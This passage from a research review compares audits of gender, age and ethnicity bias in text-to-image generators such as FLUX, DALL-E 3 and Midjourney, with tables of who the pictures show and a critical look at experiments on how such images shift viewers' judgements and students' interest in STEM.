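*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) found both patterns together in commercial generators. It tested FLUX1.1 [pro] and GPT Image 1, among others, but not DALL-E 3. The test used 25 prompts each for male-dominated jobs, female-dominated jobs and jobs without a strong stereotype, and each generator made one picture per prompt. A language model judged whether each picture showed a man, and it agreed with a human rater on 135 of 140 pictures.

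| Men | Male-dominated jobs | Jobs without a strong stereotype | Female-dominated jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| American workforce | 81% | 50% | 17% |
| All 13 generators | 93% | 68% | 23% |
| FLUX1.1 [pro] | 100% | 80% | 28% |
| GPT Image 1 | 96% | 88% | 16% |
| Gen-4 (Runway) | 96% | 40% | 4% |
| Nova Canvas (Amazon) | 64% | 44% | 38% |

The middle column is the most useful because it covers jobs that men and women hold in almost equal numbers. Men appeared in 68% of the pictures of these jobs, which is hard to explain by exaggerated stereotypes alone.

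Contreras writes that the generators also exaggerated the imbalance in female-dominated jobs, drawing 5.6 points fewer men than the workforce has. The sign appears to be wrong, because men were 22.5% of the people in these pictures and 17.0% of the workforce, although the difference isn't significant. Men were overrepresented in all three groups. Fitting the formula to the combined figures gives an *s* of 1.26 and predicts 32% women for an evenly split job, which means the generators moderately exaggerated stereotypes and also defaulted to men.

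The figures for single generators are much less certain. FLUX1.1 [pro] drew seven men in female-dominated jobs and GPT Image 1 drew four, a difference that could easily be due to chance. FLUX1.1 [pro] Ultra had exactly the same percentages as FLUX1.1 [pro], so it adds little independent evidence. Contreras works for Aymara, which makes the testing software, and has not released the full set of prompts, so outsiders can't repeat the test exactly.

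Nova Canvas drew a smaller share of men than the real workforce has in male-dominated jobs and a larger share in female-dominated ones. It was the only generator without a significant difference between the two groups of jobs. Contreras suspects that Amazon rewrites prompts or filters the pictures.

Midjourney's results look more like those of the majority. Kamali, Nasiri and Kamali (2026), in *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI*, prompted it for 67 occupations, once by name and once by description, such as "someone who helps people in hospital" for a doctor. Men appeared in 82.1% of the pictures prompted by name and 65.7% of those prompted by description. Thirteen occupations, including biologist, architect and astronaut, changed from a man to a woman when they were described instead of named, and only two changed the other way.

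The named prompts produced women for 11 occupations. Workforce figures exist for eight of them, and women are the majority in seven, including nurses (87.3%) and teachers (79.2%). Midjourney therefore followed stereotypes when it generated women. The high overall share of men suggests that it also defaulted to men, but the researchers don't report workforce shares for the other 56 occupations, some of which may be mostly male. They also generated only one image per prompt.

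*BiasIG* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion. It compares eight open generators, all older than FLUX.1, and reports that all except Stable Diffusion 1.5 represented the sexes fairly evenly. But Gupta and Brown reported that pictures from one of those seven, Stable Diffusion XL, were 81% male. DeepFace's errors and the choice of prompts could each explain part of this contradiction. *BiasIG* also found that the generators followed stereotypes more when a picture contained several people, as Wan and Chang had found for DALL-E 3.

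### Where DALL-E 3 and FLUX fit

DALL-E 3's results varied with how people used it. Through ChatGPT, it defaulted to men about as strongly as DALL-E 2 did. In the audit by Leppälampi and colleagues, women were 3.2% of the people shown in occupations where they make up 40–60% of the Finnish workforce. DALL-E 2's figure for the middle fifth of American occupations was 6.0%.

Hammad and Sowah used the API and found the reverse, a female default with weak stereotypes, probably because of prompt rewriting. In the formula, *d* was positive and *s* was close to zero.

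Wan and Chang found that stereotypes returned when DALL-E 3 drew two people with different jobs. The share of women in each job broadly followed American labour statistics, and the stereotypes were strongest for sheriffs, mechanics and secretaries. Men and women were about equally common in these pictures overall, so a male default can't explain the result.

In the Magdeburg audit, neither generator exaggerated stereotypes overall when the prompts were in English. Women were 28% of the people in DALL-E 3's STEM pictures and 26% in FLUX.1's, close to the 27% in American science and engineering jobs. In pictures of social jobs, they were 57% and 64%. If the real share in those jobs is around 80%, as it is for American teachers and social workers, both generators drew too many men in social jobs and understated the difference between the two kinds of work. This is compatible with Klassert and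 colleagues, who found no general amplification relative to German employment figures.

Across hundreds of separate jobs, the results for FLUX.1's open versions fit exaggerated stereotypes better than a male default, because the models usually increased the majority gender's share. They did so more often in male-majority jobs, so they may also default to men. FLUX1.1 [pro] shows a male default more clearly, with men in 20 of its 25 pictures of jobs without a strong stereotype.

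The two results for FLUX can be reconciled. If a generator drew only women in most female-majority jobs and mostly men in the remaining few, it would exaggerate the stereotype in most of those jobs and still draw too many men across all of them. FLUX.1 [dev] drew mostly female surgeons, which fits neither pattern and would be easy to miss in an average over many occupations.

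## Age, expression and status in the pictures, and their effect on viewers

Researchers distinguish representational bias, an imbalance in how often men and women appear, from presentational bias, a difference in how pictures portray them. A hospital brochure with ten men and ten women would have no representational bias, but it would still repeat an old stereotype about who has authority in a hospital if the men were grey-haired surgeons looking straight at the camera and the women were smiling nurses in their twenties.

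Several audits have found presentational bias in generated pictures. There is much less evidence on how the pictures affect the people who see them.

### "Competent" and "warm" people

In *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) measured both kinds of bias in 1,344 portraits from DALL-E 3 (through Microsoft Bing), Midjourney 6.1 and Stable Diffusion XL. They preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance. They made half the pictures in early March 2025 and the rest four weeks later, so that a brief quirk in one generator would not determine the result.

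To test for representational bias, the researchers asked each generator for a colour portrait photograph of a "person", a "warm person" or a "competent person". They expected more men than women overall, more women for "warm" and even more men for "competent", because of the stereotype that women are warmer and men more competent. The table gives the share of women in the 64 pictures for each generator and prompt.

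| Prompt | DALL-E 3 | Stable Diffusion XL | Midjourney 6.1 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 48% | 88% | 84% | 73% |
| Warm person | 45% | 81% | 88% | 71% |
| Competent person | 28% | 0% | 42% | 23% |

Only the prediction about "competent" held. Adding "warm" made no real difference, because the prompt "person" alone already produced mostly women. *Does AI appear fairer than it actually is?*, an article from bidt, the institute that funded the research, compares only the "warm" and "competent" pictures, which makes both words seem to have an effect.

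In Weinmann and colleagues' study, the word "competent" raised the share of men from 27% to 77%, a little less than threefold. They write that it made a man nine times more likely, but it was the odds that rose ninefold. They also note that Midjourney didn't overrepresent men as competent people, but the word still halved the share of women in its images.

The researchers suggest that the phrase "color portrait" in the prompts could favour women, and that the generators may have taken "warm" literally and drawn people in woolly hats. Their article pools the two rounds of pictures without comparing them, so it doesn't show whether anything changed over the four weeks.

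### Smiles, head tilts and face size

To test for presentational bias, the same team generated 768 portraits of a "man" or a "woman". They expected men's faces to fill more of the picture, and women to smile more often and tilt their heads sideways more. Earlier research links all three features to status. A prominent face can make someone seem more competent, while people who smile or tilt their heads seem less dominant.

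The effect sizes (*d*) in the table are in standard deviations, and the value for smiles is calculated from the published averages.

| Feature | Men | Women | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face as a share of the picture | 13% | 10% | 0.66 |
| Curve of the lips in smiling faces | 14.0° | 16.6° | 0.80 |
| Sideways head tilt | 5.6° | 7.7° | 0.35 |

DALL-E 3 came closest to equal numbers of men and women when the prompt said "person", but it had the largest gender differences in face size and head tilt. Stable Diffusion XL showed no gender difference in face size, and Midjourney showed none in head tilt.

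The result for smiles is weaker than it looks. The researchers had planned to count how many people smiled, but everyone smiled in DALL-E 3's pictures, as did 97% of people in Stable Diffusion XL's and only two people in Midjourney's. They instead measured how broad the smiles were in pictures from the first two generators. Women smiled more broadly, but the original prediction that they would smile more often did not come true.

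Whether a gender difference in portrayal is bias depends on the baseline, as it does with counts. Weinmann and colleagues treat any significant difference as bias. But they also cite research showing that women smile more broadly than men in a century of American yearbook photographs, and that gender differences in smiling grow when women know someone is watching. The generators may therefore be copying how real people pose.

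*Smiling Women Pitching Down* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2023), the earliest large audit of expression in pictures of occupations, covered 15,300 DALL-E 2 pictures of 153 jobs. It found that DALL-E 2 exaggerated the gender split between male- and female-dominated jobs, and that more women than men smiled and tipped their heads down, especially in female-dominated jobs. These patterns were stronger than in Google Images, so DALL-E 2 probably did more than reproduce the pictures people find online.

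In DALL-E 3's pictures of occupations, Leppälampi and colleagues recorded smiles on 67% of the women and 28% of the men. For Ideogram, the figures were about three-quarters and one-third. Drawing women in caring jobs, where staff are expected to smile, explains little of DALL-E 3's gap. In jobs where most Finnish workers are women, the gap only narrowed from 39 to 32 points, though this comparison is based on just 36 women.

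### Older men, younger women

Leppälampi and colleagues also looked for wrinkles and grey hair.

| Signs of ageing | DALL-E 3: women | DALL-E 3: men | Ideogram: women | Ideogram: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrinkles | 3% | 9% | 18% | 42% |
| Grey hair or beard | 0% | 18% | 3% | 29% |
| Either | 3% | 22% | 19% | 45% |

One of the 39 women in DALL-E 3's images looked older by these signs, compared with 60 of the 272 men. A careers page built from such pictures would suggest that only men stay in their professions as they get older.

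Academic titles had an even stronger effect on age. In pictures of professors, 77% of the people from DALL-E 3 and 79% of those from Ideogram had grey hair. No student from either generator had wrinkles, and only two had grey hair.

The paper doesn't divide these figures by gender, but Ideogram's totals are enough to work out a minimum for women. It drew 43 professors, of whom 30 were men and 38 had wrinkles. Even if all the men had wrinkles, at least eight of the 13 women did too. That is 62%, compared with 18% of the women in its pictures of occupations. Ideogram therefore did draw older women when the title implied seniority. DALL-E 3 drew only one female professor, too few for a comparison.

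### Age and ethnicity in the Magdeburg pictures

Böckling and colleagues sorted the people in their pictures by apparent age. DALL-E 3's were much younger than FLUX.1's.

| Apparent age | DALL-E 3 | FLUX.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 82% | 29% |
| 30 to 50 | 16% | 65% |
| Over 50 | 2% | 6% |

The ages in FLUX.1's images are more plausible for a workforce, but people over 50 are almost absent from both generators' images. The paper gives rater agreement only for gender and doesn't report whether the women looked younger than the men.

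The raters perceived few of the people as people of colour. Of 1,612 people in DALL-E 3's pictures, they perceived 156 as Asian and 21 as other people of colour (11% in total). Of 819 people in FLUX.1's pictures, they perceived none as Asian and 35 (4%) as other people of colour. Both groups probably include people shown in social jobs as well as STEM ones, since 819 is the number of people in all of FLUX.1's pictures.

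The language of the prompt seems to have affected how often FLUX.1 drew people of colour. They made up 14% of the people drawn for English prompts and 0.3% of those drawn for German prompts. English prompts produced 33 of the 35 people of colour, but those 33 could come from a handful of group pictures, so the true difference is uncertain.

Klassert and colleagues found a far smaller share of white people in DALL-E 3's pictures than the other audit did. This may be because prompt rewriting added mentions of people's descent that reached the image model only in Klassert and colleagues' audit.

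### Do generated pictures change viewers' judgements?

News media, teaching materials and advertising increasingly use generated pictures, according to Döring, Le and Shevtsova (2026), so many people see them without writing a prompt.

The most direct test of their effect comes from Glickman and Sharot (2025), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. They used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to make 100 portraits of financial managers, 85 of which showed white men. By the researchers' figures, men of all ethnicities hold only 44% of these jobs in the United States. They then ran an experiment with 100 people recruited online:

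1. Participants saw photographs of six real people, a man and a woman from each of three groups (white, Asian and Black), and picked the likeliest financial manager. They did this 100 times with different photographs.
2. Half the participants then saw the generated portraits, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, in 100 rounds. The other half saw abstract patterns called fractals.
3. Everyone repeated the first task.

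After the portraits, participants picked white men 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4%. After the fractals, the figure fell slightly, from 28.4% to 27.3%. The difference between the two changes is 7 percentage points (*d* = 0.46, *p* = 0.02), with a 95% confidence interval of 1 to 13 points, so the effect could be very small or quite large. The published figures for men of all three groups, added together, show a similar pattern, rising from 53.7% to 58.4% after the portraits and falling from 49.2% to 47.8% after the fractals.

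A follow-up experiment replicated the finding. But the fractals are a weak control because they don't show managers. A group that saw portraits matching the real workforce would have shown whether the excess of white men caused the change. Participants who had just seen 300 portraits of managers may also have guessed the purpose of the study. The researchers tested people immediately after they saw the images and say nobody yet knows how long the effect lasts.

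In another of their experiments, 120 people estimated the direction of moving dots with help from different algorithms. A biased algorithm made people's own estimates more biased, while an accurate one made them more accurate. The two effects were equally large, but participants thought the biased algorithm had influenced them less than the accurate one had. If the same is true of pictures, viewers may not notice that a skewed set of images has affected them.

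### Evidence from pictures found online

Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, ran a larger experiment, but with pictures from Google. They recruited a nationally representative sample of 450 Americans, and 423 finished. Participants in two groups each looked up 22 occupations from science, technology and the arts, with one group searching for pictures and the other for written descriptions in Google News. A control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. After each search, participants rated an occupation from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

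Ratings in the picture group were on average 0.06 further from zero, in either direction, than in the other two groups (*p* < 0.001), while reading text made no difference. This average effect is small on a scale from 0 to 1, but the difference was much larger for some occupations. "Model" was rated −0.32 in the text group and −0.62 in the picture group.

One reason is that a text about a doctor can leave out gender, while a picture of a doctor's face usually shows it. That can't be the whole explanation, because people who had uploaded a gendered picture also gave stronger ratings than those who had uploaded a gendered text (0.41 against 0.35).

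Participants also took an implicit association test, the test that Wang and colleagues adapted for generated pictures. The picture group linked men with science and women with the liberal arts more strongly than the control group did, and still did three days later. It did not differ significantly from the text group (*p* = 0.09), and Guilbeault and colleagues call the implicit results only suggestive.

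Generated pictures probably work in a similar way, since they show gender just as plainly. But participants in this experiment chose their own pictures from the web, and people might trust a picture less, or more, when they know a machine made it. Preliminary findings reported by bidt suggest that people consider AI systems fairer than human creators but think AI-generated media need closer checking. *Algorithmic bias in image-generating artificial intelligence* (Messingschlager and Appel, 2026) examines responses to bias in generated pictures, and Weinmann and colleagues cite it as early evidence that users may fail to notice the bias.

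### Young people's interest in STEM careers

No published experiment seems to have tested whether stereotyped generated pictures of engineers put young people off engineering. In the closest study, *Effects of Videos With AI-Generated Images*, Romanik and Wegner (2025) used narrated videos to show students generated pictures of a diverse range of STEM professionals. They surveyed 137 participants, including a control group, before and after the programme.

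The videos had no significant effect on students' interest in STEM (*p* = 0.374), their STEM career aspirations (*p* = 0.780), their confidence in their abilities or what they expected from a STEM career. Romanik and Wegner saw hints of a benefit and suggest building the videos more fully into lessons. A study of this size could easily miss a small effect, so the result doesn't show that such pictures are useless.

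Claims that generated pictures influence career choices therefore rest on research into other media, where attempts to counter stereotypes have had mixed results. In an experiment summarised by Harvard Kennedy School, 60 Californian girls aged six to nine watched television clips. Those who saw women in STEM showed no more interest in it than the control group, perhaps because they watched the clip only once. De Gioannis (2024) notes in *Exposing students to professionals working in male- and female-dominated sectors* that studies of role models in STEM have also had inconsistent results. The pair form, which gives both the masculine and feminine job titles, did raise girls' confidence about male-typed jobs, but those experiments did not use generated pictures.
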